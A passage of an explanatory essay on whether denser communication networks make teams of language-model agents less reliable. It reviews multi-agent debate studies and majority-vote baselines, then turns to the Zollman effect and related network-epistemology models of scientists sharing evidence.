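# Does denser communication make teams of language model agents less reliable?

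## What counts as denser communication, and what counts as reliable?

A language model agent is one running instance of a language model, with its own prompt and memory. Developers increasingly put several agents on the same problem and let them exchange messages in ordinary language. The team may be five copies of one model solving a math problem, or a large network of assistants with different tools. Either way, someone has to decide which agents read which messages.

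An agent that reads more of its peers' work has more chances to catch its own mistakes, but also more chances to adopt theirs. Philosophers of science call a version of this worry the Zollman effect. In some formal models, a research community reaches the truth more often when its members hear from fewer colleagues.

Designers of agent teams have mostly not treated the matter as a choice at all. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies describing 151 ways of running a debate among agents. In 72.2% of them every agent could read every other, which the reviewers put down to convention and not to any systematic comparison. (The figure includes debates between two agents, where there is only one link to have.)

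### How a debate runs

Most of the evidence comes from multi-agent debate. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version. Each agent first answers the question alone, with some randomness in the sampling so that copies of one model do not all write the same thing. The program running the debate then pastes the answers of each agent's linked peers into that agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. All agents revise at the same time, so no agent sees a peer's revision until the next round. After several rounds, the program takes a majority vote.

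Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the same procedure as a formula. Let y(i, t) be agent i's answer after t rounds of exchange. It depends on the question and on the previous answers y(j, t − 1) of every agent j that i can see, including i itself. The team's answer after T rounds is the most common answer among the y(i, T). When T = 0, this is a plain vote among agents that never communicated.

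Approaches differ in when agents speak and how the final decision is made. Motger and colleagues found that agents speak one after another in 42.4% of approaches and simultaneously in 47.0%, and that a designated judge makes the final decision in 39.1%.

### Links, density and path length

The communication network is the graph whose nodes are agents and whose links show who sees whose messages. An agent's degree is the number of other agents to which it has a link. Density is the number of links divided by the largest number possible. With N agents and E links,

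D = 2E / (N(N − 1)).

Six agents can form at most 15 links. The complete network has all 15, so its density D is 1. The cycle, a ring where each agent has two neighbours, has 6 links, so D = 6/15 = 2/5. Li and colleagues compared these two networks and two of intermediate density.

Path length is the average number of links on the shortest route between two agents. In the six-agent ring, each agent has two others at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3, which averages to 1.8.

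| Network of six agents | Links | Degree | Density | Path length | Messages per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15 | 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 30 |
| Four neighbours each | 12 | 4 | 4/5 | 1.2 | 24 |
| Three neighbours each | 9 | 3 | 3/5 | 1.4 | 18 |
| Cycle | 6 | 2 | 2/5 | 1.8 | 12 |
| Hub with one extra link | 6 | 1 to 5 | 2/5 | 1.6 | 12 |

Path length matters because a claim travels one link per round. Opposite agents in the ring are three links apart, so a debate with two rounds of exchange ends before either can influence the other. Li and colleagues observed this delay when they placed one stronger model among five weaker ones. The stronger agent could pass on what it knew in one round of exchange when it was linked to all five, but needed two when it was linked only to a weaker agent at the centre.

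The last two rows of the table have the same density but different path lengths. In the hub network, one agent has a link to each of the other five, and two of those five also share a link. This network has 6 links, as the ring does, but no two agents are more than two links apart. The hub agent also reads five answers per round, while three of its neighbours read only one.

He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, provide a cleaner example. They used eight networks of 16 agents, each with 24 links and three neighbours per agent. All eight have a density of 0.2, but their path lengths range from 2.20 to 3.87, so density cannot explain any differences among those teams. Path length might not be the cause either, because clustering, the tendency of an agent's neighbours to be neighbours of each other, ranks the networks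 in a similar order. Distance can also be measured for each task. Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2026), in *DecArena*, spread software tools over networks in which each agent can contact only its neighbours, so a request for a distant tool has to pass through other agents. They sort tasks by the number of links between the agent that receives the task and the owner of the farthest tool the task needs.

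Density is also hard to compare across teams of different sizes. A ring of N agents has density 2/(N − 1), which is 0.4 for six agents and 0.002 for a thousand, although each agent reads two peers in both. Degree better describes what a single agent faces.

### What changes along with density

Removing links from a debate usually changes several other things, and any of them might be what helps or hurts.

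The most direct measure of density is the amount of text each agent reads. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) points out that a fully connected team of n agents sends n(n − 1) messages per round. In most debates, those messages are whole answers. Motger and colleagues found that 86.1% of approaches pass messages on word for word and 10.6% summarise them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, replacing the fully connected network with a ring removed 60% of the links and cut input text by 41.5% on one set of mathematics problems and 43.6% on another. Input text fell by less than 60%, presumably because the question and the instructions stay in every prompt.

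An agent in a sparse team has fewer peers and also a shorter prompt, and prompt length could itself affect reliability. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) lists the longer prompt as one source of failure in debate because it can unsettle an agent's reasoning regardless of what the peers wrote. A designer could reduce the text without removing links by having agents exchange summaries. The number of neighbours can also confound comparisons between types of network. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) compares random networks with "small-world" networks, which have tight local clusters and a few long-range links. Each agent reads a summary of all its neighbours' beliefs, so according to the study, a gap between the two types could come from the number of neighbours rather than from clustering or path length. The study therefore records each feature separately.

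Density also affects how long a team keeps disagreeing. Li and colleagues found that sparser teams took more rounds to reach the same answer, and that agents almost never changed their minds once they all agreed. A sparse team therefore spends more rounds of the same debate in disagreement. It isn't clear how much those extra rounds help. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), average accuracy over ten mixed teams rose from 84.6% with one round to 87.2% with two, then stayed flat through five. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) controls both the length of deliberation and repeated draws of the same peer when it tests sparse debate.

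Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, distinguish independent teams (no exchange, outputs combined at the end), decentralised teams (agents talk to each other), centralised teams (everything passes through one agent) and hybrids of the last two. A centralised team of six, including the coordinator, has five links and a density of 1/3, only a little below the ring's. But the coordinator reads everything and can filter or rewrite what the others get. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that this can greatly affect accuracy. With five agents and two rounds, replacing full exchange with a central agent lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 88.7% to 73.0%. On medical questions, the same change raised accuracy slightly, from 80.5% to 81.6%.

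Teams with identical networks may still behave differently. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight models revise their stated confidence in a claim after hearing from a peer. The size of the revision depended on how the peer phrased the message, so two teams with the same links and starting opinions can end up with different opinions. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen interacting design decisions in any debate. Comparing sparse and dense teams therefore shows the effect of density only if the other decisions are the same.

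### What "reliable" can mean

Nearly everyone reports final accuracy, the share of questions the team answers correctly. It measures only the net effect of communication, so it can hide many changes from wrong answers to right ones and from right answers to wrong ones.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, ran the same agents on the same questions with and without communication to measure how often it turned right answers wrong and wrong answers right. On GSM8K, full debate turned 5.9% of the agents' right answers wrong and 54.7% of their wrong answers right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it turned 25.6% of right answers wrong and 11.1% of wrong answers right. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA still rose by 3.2 points. The figures imply that only about one in five of the agents' independent answers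 was right, so there were few right answers to lose and many wrong ones to correct.

*The Cost of Consensus* defines the vulnerability rate as the chance that an agent abandons a right answer after reading its peers, and the recovery rate as the chance that it corrects a wrong one. Ministral, a small model, had a vulnerability rate of 70% on a hard arithmetic set.

Counting changed answers without checking their direction is much less informative. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) isolated 487 cases in which an agent adopted a peer's answer only after reading the peer's full reasoning. About 30% went from wrong to right, 34% from right to wrong, and 36% from one wrong answer to another. The whole set would be poorly described as conformity, which here means changing an answer because others hold a different one, not because of their evidence.

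For a single known mistake, the natural measure is how many agents adopt it and whether it reaches the team's final answer. Researchers can test this by planting an error in one agent. They also need a comparison run without communication, because models often make the same mistake independently, which could otherwise look as if it had spread between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

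The remaining measure is whether agreement signals correctness. A user who sees nine agents agree will trust the answer more than if they had split five to four, which is reasonable if the agents are independent. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), independent votes add up as separate pieces of evidence on the log-odds scale. Suppose the question is yes-or-no, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each agent is right 70% of the time. Each vote for an answer then multiplies its odds by 7/3, and an opposing vote cancels it. A five-to-four split leaves odds of 7 to 3, the same as one agent alone, while a unanimous nine gives odds of about 2,000 to 1. But if eight of the nine copied the first, the odds are still 7 to 3, because the copied votes add no evidence.

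Real teams fall somewhere between those extremes, and Huang and colleagues found that majorities with the same share of votes can differ in accuracy under different networks. The size of the majority understated how often it was right when agents answered GSM8K independently, but overstated this when they answered TruthfulQA in a chain, with each agent reading all earlier answers.

Fast or frequent agreement should not count as reliability, because agents can agree more often without being more accurate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, debate among copies of one model produced 83.5% consensus on the hard arithmetic set, against 73.0% when agents re-examined their own work alone, without a matching gain in accuracy. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave agents the starting answers of people who had discussed a logic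 puzzle in groups. The agent groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, depending on the model's mode, and their consensus did not track accuracy.

### Why the comparison has to include a vote

A communicating team will often beat a single agent for a reason that has nothing to do with communication. Take five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time, on a question with two possible answers. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

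- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%
- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%

The total is about 84%. A debating team of five that scored 80% would look like a ten-point improvement over one agent, but the debate would have lowered the team's score by four points.

On hard questions, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single agent. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the vote can do better than that, because the right answer only has to be the most common one and the wrong votes may be split among several answers.

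The 84% also depends on the agents making mistakes independently, which copies of one model don't do. If all five made exactly the same mistakes, the vote would score 70%, no better than a single agent. So the majority vote baseline has to come from actually running the same agents without messages and taking their most common answer. When all the agents are samples of one model, researchers call this self-consistency.

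Choi and colleagues compared debate with a plain vote, using five agents on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, a single agent scored 87.1%, two-round full debate 88.7%, and the plain vote 94.0%. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the scores were 72.1%, 73.8% and 76.9%. Debate beat the vote on a few sets, including common-sense questions (85.7% against 83.0%).

Debate also uses more computation than a vote among the same agents, because every agent answers several times. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* controlled for this by comparing three agents debating over three rounds with a vote among nine independent samples, across 23 models. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three tasks with room for improvement, but had no advantage over the nine-sample vote. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) similarly compared debate with self-consistency at six token budgets between 6,000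 and 32,000, and found that they never differed by more than 0.7 points, which was always within the margin of error. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better on average under the same compute limit, with many individual wins and losses cancelling out.

Li and colleagues got a more favourable result for debate. On 100 competition-style mathematics questions with GPT-3.5, debate on the complete network scored 64.0% and self-consistency scored 60.0%, a difference of four questions.

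## Why might scientists do better when they hear less from each other?

Economists and philosophers worked out the case for sparse communication years before anyone built teams of language models. They considered people who must choose between two methods while still learning which works better. Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, modelled how such people learn from their own experience and their neighbours'. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, treated them as scientists and simulated small communities with different communication networks. The Zollman effect is named after those simulations.

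### Two drugs, one of them slightly better

Suppose a group of doctors treats a disease with drug A, which everyone knows works half the time. A new drug, B, has a success rate of either 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e, where e is a small positive number, and nobody knows which. In the simulations B is better, but the doctors have to discover that.

Each doctor is an agent with a credence, the probability it assigns to B being the better drug. In every round, agents with a credence above 0.5 prescribe B and the rest prescribe A. Each agent treats n patients with its chosen drug and counts the successes. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its credence based on its own count and its neighbours' counts.

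O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, point out that only trials of B are informative, since A's success rate is already known. So if an agent and all its neighbours prescribe A in a round, that agent's credence doesn't change.

The agents are simpler than real doctors in two ways. They never prescribe the drug they think is worse, even to learn more about it. They also learn from their neighbours' results but not from their neighbours' choices, whereas a real doctor who saw a colleague give up on B might suspect that the colleague had heard of bad results elsewhere. Bala and Goyal (1996) explain in *Learning from Neighbors*, an earlier draft of their paper, that they made these assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable and to isolate the effect of who sees whom.

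### How a batch of results changes a belief

Say an agent tries B on n patients and sees k successes. If B is the better drug, the probability of that particular sequence of results is

(0.5 + e)^k × (0.5 − e)^(n − k).

If B is the worse drug, the two rates swap places:

(0.5 − e)^k × (0.5 + e)^(n − k).

Bayes' rule tells the agent to multiply its odds that B is better by the first probability divided by the second, which simplifies to

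((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e))^(2k − n).

The exponent, 2k − n, is the number of successes minus the number of failures. A batch with equal numbers of each has an exponent of zero and leaves every agent's credence unchanged. An agent that sees several batches multiplies their factors together, so it has the same credence as if it had treated all those patients itself.

Zollman's simulations used e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, according to Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* With those settings, B cures 501 patients in an average batch, but chance moves the count up or down by about 16 in a typical batch. About one batch in ten has 480 successes or fewer. For a batch of exactly 480, the exponent is −40 and the factor is

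(0.501 / 0.499)^(−40) ≈ 0.852.

An agent with a credence of 0.53 has odds of 0.53/0.47, or about 1.128. After this batch its odds are about 0.961, which is a credence of 0.49, so it now prefers A. Any other agent that sees the batch and started with a credence between 0.50 and just under 0.54 also now prefers A.

### One unlucky batch in two networks

Now suppose ten agents all start at 0.53, so they all prescribe B. One gets the batch of 480, and the other nine get exactly 500 each.

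In the complete network, all ten agents see the bad batch, so their credences fall to 0.49 and they switch to A. From then on nobody prescribes B, so nobody produces the data that could correct their mistake, and their credences stay at 0.49 however long the simulation runs.

In the cycle, only the unlucky agent and its two neighbours see the batch. These three switch to A, while the other seven stay at 0.53 and keep testing B. The unlucky agent learns nothing in the next round, because both its neighbours have also switched. But each of those neighbours still has one neighbour testing B. A single batch of 505 or more from that agent is enough to switch the neighbour back to B, and B produces such a batch about two times in five.

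The example is extreme because everyone starts with the same weak preference. Zollman drew the starting credences at random between 0 and 1, so a group of ten usually includes someone far too confident in B to give it up after one bad batch. The group then abandons B only after a longer run of bad luck.

In an example from Zollman, four researchers have credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better, which it is. The two above 0.5 test it, and both get results that are one and a half times as likely if the treatment is worse as if it is better. When everyone sees both results, even the most optimistic researcher falls from 0.66 to 0.46, so none of the four tests the treatment again. If that researcher had seen only their own result, their credence would have fallen to about 0.56 and they would have run another test. Each result has a 0.4 chance of being misleading,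 so the chance that both are is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

### How often does a fully connected group go wrong?

In the complete network, everyone sees the same data, so everyone's odds change by the same factor each round, and the agent who was most optimistic about B at the start is always the last to give up on it. The group gives up on B only if that agent's credence falls below 0.5, and a short calculation gives a good estimate of the chance that this happens.

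Call the most optimistic agent's starting credence c, and suppose that each round changes beliefs only a little. A Bayesian agent's expected future credence always equals its present one. Let q be the probability, by the agent's own lights, that its credence will at some point fall to 0.5. If it never does, it will end up close to 1. So

c = 0.5q + 1 × (1 − q), which gives q = 2(1 − c).

In half of the cases where the credence falls to 0.5, B is in fact the better drug. The probability that B is better and the group abandons it is therefore 1 − c. Given that B is better, the probability of abandoning it is

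(1 − c) / c.

If the most optimistic agent starts with a credence of 0.9, the group has a one in nine chance of abandoning the better drug. Averaging over random starting credences gives a failure rate of about 11% for ten agents and 19% for six. The 11% rate matches simulations of ten agents with e = 0.001, where the complete network reached the truth about 89% of the time, compared with about 97% for the cycle.

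The cycle does better because its agents don't all depend on the same evidence. Bala and Goyal call two agents locally independent if no agent's results are visible to both of them. In a cycle of ten, agents 1, 4 and 7 are locally independent, because each sees only its own results and those of the agents on either side. No two agents are locally independent in a complete network, because every agent sees everyone's results.

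Local independence matters because a single agent that never gives up on the better option can lead the whole group to it. Bala and Goyal prove that all agents in a connected network end up with equally good options, so the others eventually take the better option too. If m locally independent agents start out optimistic enough that each has at least a probability λ of never giving up on the better option, the chance that the whole group settles on the worse one is at most (1 − λ)^m. Bala and Goyal also simulated rings of different sizes and found that the chance of failure fell roughly exponentially as the ring grew.

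Adding links can remove this protection even in an infinite population. Bala and Goyal imagine agents along an endless line, each of whom sees the agents on either side. Everyone also sees the same five agents, the "Royal Family". Each agent tries its chosen option once per round. Suppose e = 0.1, so B works 60% of the time, and everyone starts with a credence between 0.5 and 0.69. All of them try B in the first round.

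The chance that B fails for all five royals is 0.4^5, or about 1%. If that happens, every agent sees at least five failures and at most three successes, from itself and its two neighbours. Two more failures than successes multiply the odds that B is better by (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9, which is enough to bring every credence below 0.5. Everyone switches to A permanently, even though infinitely many agents have just succeeded with B. Without the Royal Family, the whole population ends up with B with probability 1.

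### What happened in Zollman's simulations

The Royal Family example does not show whether the trouble comes from having many links or from having a few agents whom everybody sees. It also depends on an infinite population. Zollman therefore simulated groups of up to about ten agents in three networks: the cycle, the complete network, and the wheel, a ring in which one agent is also linked to everyone else. Each simulation stopped when all the agents had chosen A or when all had a credence above 0.9999 in B. Zollman ran each case 10,000 times.

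Scientists in the cycle reached the truth most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. Nobody in a complete network is more central than anyone else, so its poor performance suggests that the number of links matters more than the presence of a central scientist.

Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six agents. Each six-agent network reached the truth in 80% to 90% of runs. The complete network was near the bottom of that range, at about 81% by the estimate above. Among the six-agent networks, density predicted success better than any other common measure of network structure. Clustering was the only other measure that significantly improved the prediction, with less clustered networks doing better. How unevenly the links were distributed made no difference.

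Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group. With six agents, such a network has five links, one fewer than the cycle, and a density of 1/3.

Zollman also looked at why sparse groups keep testing B for longer, comparing the complete six-agent network with the most reliable one. After disappointing results for B, about four times as many agents changed treatment in the complete network. When only one agent was still testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round. That last agent had only one new batch of results to consider in either network, so the difference must come from what it believed beforehand. In the complete network, it had already seen everybody's bad results and was closer to giving up on B.

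### The cost in time

Results spread more slowly in sparse networks, which made the networks more reliable but also slower to succeed, because good results took longer to reach everyone. Among the six-agent networks, the average time for successful groups to become confident in B ranged from 200 to 1,400 rounds, depending on the network. The five fastest networks were complete or missing at most three links, and none of the five most reliable was nearly that dense. Zollman found that a small gain in accuracy could come with a large increase in time.

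These comparisons also assume that B is better. If B is worse, every group eventually settles on A, because agents who keep testing B learn that it is worse and agents who stop testing it are already using the right drug. Sparse communication then delays the right decision without making it more likely. If only half of new drugs were improvements, the cycle's eight-point advantage with ten agents would shrink to four points on average.

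Accuracy here means only that everyone ends up with the right belief. It doesn't measure how many patients receive the worse drug while the group is deciding, so a slower group could be more accurate and still cure fewer people over a given period.

Zollman wrote that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same for any difference in success rates, but Rosenstock and colleagues later found that the advantage of sparse networks disappears when B is easier to tell apart from A.

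### Stubborn agents can replace missing links

In 2010 Zollman published a second version of the model, in which agents know neither drug's success rate. Each agent now has a separate belief about each drug, described by a beta distribution. This is a probability distribution over possible success rates, with two parameters, α and β. One can think of α as a number of imagined past successes and β as a number of imagined past failures. The agent's best estimate of the success rate is α / (α + β). After s successes in n real trials, it becomes

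(α + s) / (α + β + n).

The values of α and β determine how stubborn an agent is. An agent with α = β = 2 has an initial estimate of 0.5, backed by only four imagined trials. If it sees 480 successes in 1,000 trials, its estimate drops to 482/1,004, or about 0.480. An agent with α = β = 3,500 also starts at 0.5, but the same results lower its estimate only to 3,980/8,000, or 0.4975.

An agent that gives up on the better drug may now return to it if the other drug works less well than expected, but this can be unlikely. In these simulations, the true success rates were 0.5 and 0.499. An agent that has abandoned the better drug after estimating its success rate at 0.480 will see the other drug work about 49.9% of the time, so it has little reason to switch back.

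Zollman first drew α and β at random between 0 and 4, so a single batch outweighed an agent's prior beliefs. After 10,000 rounds, the cycle was again the most likely to have every agent choosing the better drug, followed by the wheel and then the complete network.

The next simulations used seven agents and raised the upper limit on α and β, which allowed for more stubborn agents. The networks ranked in the same order up to a limit of about 1,000. Around 3,000, all three performed almost equally well, though slightly worse than the best network at either extreme. At still higher limits the order reversed, and the complete network was by far the most reliable.

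Part of the reason is that a stubborn group doesn't need protection from a few unlucky batches. Its members keep trying different drugs even when they all see the same results, and sharing everything gives them enough data to eventually agree. In the cycle, each agent sees at most three batches per round instead of seven, which is often too few to change such strong beliefs within 10,000 rounds. Zollman counted groups that still disagreed by then as failures. They had not agreed on the wrong drug, so the combination would presumably have looked less harmful with a later deadline.

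Zollman concluded that groups benefit from transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for the group to test the alternatives and then gives way to consensus. Either sparse links or stubborn beliefs can provide it. A group needs one of them to avoid agreeing too early, but with both it may not agree in time.

The main historical example is peptic ulcer disease. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. Most researchers dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers and worked on stomach acid instead. Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly, but few people were still looking for it. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory around 1980 and received a Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman suggests that the truth might have come out sooner if fewer people had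 read Palmer's study, or if more of its readers had been too stubborn to believe it. Zollman admits that this is speculation about a single case, but the case shows how a field can stop collecting the evidence it needs.

### The argument as a list of premises

The models support sparse communication only under certain conditions, and each of these may or may not hold for a different kind of group:

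1. **Honest results often mislead.** The options are so similar, or the batches so small, that the better one regularly looks worse. If one batch could settle the matter, sparse links would only slow the group down.
2. **Evidence about an option comes only from trying it.** If researchers went on receiving data about B after giving up on it, they could correct their mistake in any network.
3. **Agents always take the option they currently think better.** An agent who occasionally tried the other one would keep producing evidence about it, even when everyone had the same opinion.
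4. **Some agents favour the better option at the start.** Links cannot preserve disagreement that was never there. If all the agents in the 2007 model start below 0.5, nobody ever tests B.
5. **Agents share evidence, and they weigh it correctly.** What passes along a link is a fresh set of results, which the receiving agent counts once and treats exactly like its own. Nobody adopts a conclusion just because a neighbour holds it.
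6. **Agents are easy enough to persuade.** With very stubborn agents, the complete network does better.
7. **The group has time, and final accuracy is what matters.** A sparse group that has to stop early may still be divided, with some of its members on the wrong option.

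## How robust is the advantage of sparse networks in models and human experiments?

Zollman's first simulations compared drugs with success rates of 0.5 and 0.501 in groups of up to about ten agents. Rosenstock and colleagues reran them with success rates of up to 0.7 for the better drug, batches of 1 to 6,000 patients per agent, and groups of up to 100 agents. They compared the cycle with the complete network, running at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. Over most of this range, the cycle was slower than the complete network and no more reliable.

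### Easier problems and larger groups

With ten agents and batches of 1,000 patients, the cycle's advantage shrinks quickly as drug B improves:

| True success rate of B | Batches in which B cures fewer than half | Advantage of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | about 8 points |
| 0.51 | 25% | under 2 points |
| 0.525 | 5% | none |

The middle column follows from the binomial distribution. In Zollman's setting, B looks worse than A in almost half of all batches, so runs of misleading results are common. At a success rate of 0.525, B looks worse in one batch in twenty, and the agents in both networks find the better drug almost every time.

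Smaller batches make the advantage of sparse networks larger again. Agents need about the same total number of patients to settle the question whatever the batch size, but with small batches they reconsider more often, and each time they may be reacting to a short run of misleading results.

Larger groups gain less from sparse links. The complete network has a failure rate of (1 − c)/c, where c is the most optimistic member's starting credence. This rate averages roughly 1/(N − 1) for N agents, or 1.0% for 100 agents. Rosenstock and colleagues found a similar rate in simulations with 100 agents, where the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%. The cycle's advantage was less than one percentage point, and it took an average of 1,977 rounds to settle, compared with 20 for the complete network.

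The same formula helps explain why clearer evidence removes the effect. It assumes that the optimist's credence drifts down to 0.5 in small steps. When each round is more informative, the credence tends to jump past 0.5. If it lands at s, the chance of abandoning the better drug becomes

((1 − c) / c) × (s / (1 − s)).

For an optimist who starts at 0.9, that is one in 9 if s = 0.5 but one in 81 if s = 0.1. Strong evidence rarely misleads a group, so a sparse network has few mistakes to prevent.

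Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network do better than the cycle in this model. They allow that the cycle might still have an advantage too small for their simulations to detect. Reversing the ranking requires changing how the agents learn.

### Agents that keep exploring

Zollman's agents never try a drug they think is worse. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) drops that assumption. Each of its eight agents keeps a running average of the payoffs it has seen from two options. It usually takes the option with the higher average, but with probability ε it tries the other one. The worse option always pays 0. The better one pays a random amount with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9, so it often pays less than 0.

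When ε was low, agents in the cycle earned more on average. When ε was high, agents in the complete network did.

Rosenstock and colleagues got the same two results with ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.35. Their agents took the chosen option 50 times per round. The average of 50 payoffs from the better option falls below zero about 22% of the time, so a group can easily abandon it. If all eight agents have abandoned it, the chance that at least one tries it again in the next round is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, with ε = 0.05 and 97% with ε = 0.35. A group that explores this much keeps getting evidence about both options whatever its members believe. It therefore doesn't need a few isolated members who still favor the better option to keep testing it, and it benefits from letting everyone see every result.

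The problem's difficulty mattered here too. Making it easier, by raising the better option's mean payoff from 1 to 4 or lowering its standard deviation from 9 to 3, removed the cycle's advantage among cautious agents and the complete network's advantage among exploratory ones.

An agent that explores by trying the option that looks worse usually expects a lower payoff that round, but everyone who sees the result can learn from it. Kummerfeld and Zollman dispute the common view that scientists do best when left alone.

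### A source that keeps repeating the same error

In the models discussed so far, shared results mislead only by chance. *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) adds a source that always misleads in the same direction. Its example is diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. By 1954, four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked. Doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s, which Holman and Bruner attribute largely to the drug companies' marketing.

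Their model has six doctors and a company. Suppose drug A works 51% of the time and the company's drug B works 50% of the time. The company reports only on B and inflates its results. If it inflates them by three points, B appears to work 53% of the time. Every doctor sees these reports and gives them the same weight as a colleague's results.

If all the doctors prescribe A, the only new data about B come from the company, and sooner or later someone switches. That doctor's own results then dilute the company's. With one company batch averaging 53% and m honest batches averaging 50%, the combined average is

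50 + 3/(m + 1) percent.

This is below A's 51% only if m is at least 3. So about three doctors have to use the inferior drug to keep the others away from it. Everyone sees their results in a complete network, but in a sparser one each doctor's results reach fewer colleagues, so more doctors have to repeat the test.

Holman and Bruner measured which drug the doctors used in the second half of a 2,000-round simulation. Doctors in the complete network used the better drug 63% of the time, compared with 42% in the wheel. The doctors could not settle on the better drug for good in either network, because the company never stopped.

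The result depends on the company reaching every doctor. A sparse network can limit the spread of an error that starts with one member, but when everyone hears the error directly, the network mainly hinders the correction.

Letting doctors decide whom to trust helped much more than adding links. In a second version, each doctor tests whether a source's results are statistically compatible with their own beliefs and adjusts the source's weight accordingly. When the company exaggerated by eight points, doctors with fixed links almost never prescribed the better drug, while doctors who could adjust their trust prescribed it 80% of the time. Doctors caught larger exaggerations more easily. But some kept trusting the company because its reports had already shaped the beliefs they were checking it against.

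A similar rule generally makes a group's beliefs less accurate in Weatherall and O'Connor's *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018). Its agents discount evidence from anyone whose beliefs differ from their own, whereas Holman and Bruner's doctors judge a source by its data. The agents split into lasting camps even though they can all see each other's results.

There is some evidence that people can make good use of the freedom to choose their connections. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, Shirado (2022) had 2,786 people in 120 groups play a repeated game about an unpredictable threat. At first, their networks spread false information and discouraged necessary action. When players could change their links, their decisions improved over time.

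### Pressure to agree

*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) models scientists who care about the evidence but also about doing what their neighbours do. Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician, had the same problem. He had overseen a smallpox inoculation in Turkey and knew that the method worked, but he still hesitated to perform it in front of his British colleagues.

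An agent in this model values option A at

estimated success rate of A + k(a − b),

where a and b are the numbers of neighbours who chose A and B in the last round, and k is the strength of the wish to conform. The value of B has the same form with a and b swapped. In the main simulations the true success rates were 0.50 and 0.55. With k = 0.1, having one more neighbour on A than on B adds 0.1 to the value of A and takes 0.1 from the value of B. This swing of 0.2 is four times the real difference between the options.

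Groups of ten agents on random networks all chose the better option in 96% of runs when the strength of conformity, k, was close to zero, but in only 55% when k was 0.1. With k = 0.5, groups did about as well as guessing, finding the best of three options in 34% of runs, the best of four in 25% and the best of five in 19%. Without conformity, they found the best of five in more than 88% of runs.

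The cycle resisted this pressure better than the other networks. At k = 0.1, its agents all took the better option in 87% of runs, compared with 57% in the wheel. In a cycle, an agent on the border between two opinions has one neighbour holding each, so the pressures cancel and the agent chooses based on the evidence. In the wheel, the central agent has the most influence but is also under the most pressure.

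The networks differed little when k was close to zero, so the cycle's advantage here depended mostly on conformity. Each link in this model carries both evidence and social pressure, and the cycle does well because it limits the pressure, not for the reason Zollman gave. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest studying networks in which agents see everyone's evidence but want to conform only to a small group.

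A network with few links overall doesn't always have this protection. Weatherall and O'Connor also tried two fully connected groups with a single link between them. When conformity was strong enough, the two groups settled on different options in 25% to 50% of runs. The agent with the outside link learned which option was better, but followed its own group and so never produced the results that might have persuaded the others. In networks of 50 agents with many tight clusters, having fewer links per agent made such splits more common.

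Zollman argued in 2010 that conformity can improve a group's beliefs. In that model, each agent receives one private piece of evidence, states an opinion, and then adopts the majority opinion among its neighbours. Copying lets agents combine evidence they have no other way to share. Weatherall and O'Connor accept the argument for such cases, but the agents in their model already see each other's data and can keep collecting more, so copying adds little. In the cycle network, however, conformity could cut the rounds needed for everyone to take the better option by a quarter or more, with little loss of accuracy.

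The choice between these models matters for any group whose members exchange conclusions. Ignoring a member's conclusion wastes information if that member can't share the evidence behind it directly, but if the group already has all the evidence, counting how many members agree gives some of it extra weight.

### Scientists who argue

In *Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018), agents exchange arguments rather than trial results. Three rival theories each contain 85 arguments, which can attack arguments in the other theories. A theory can defend one of its arguments if it has an answer to every attack on that argument. The best theory can defend all 85 of its arguments.

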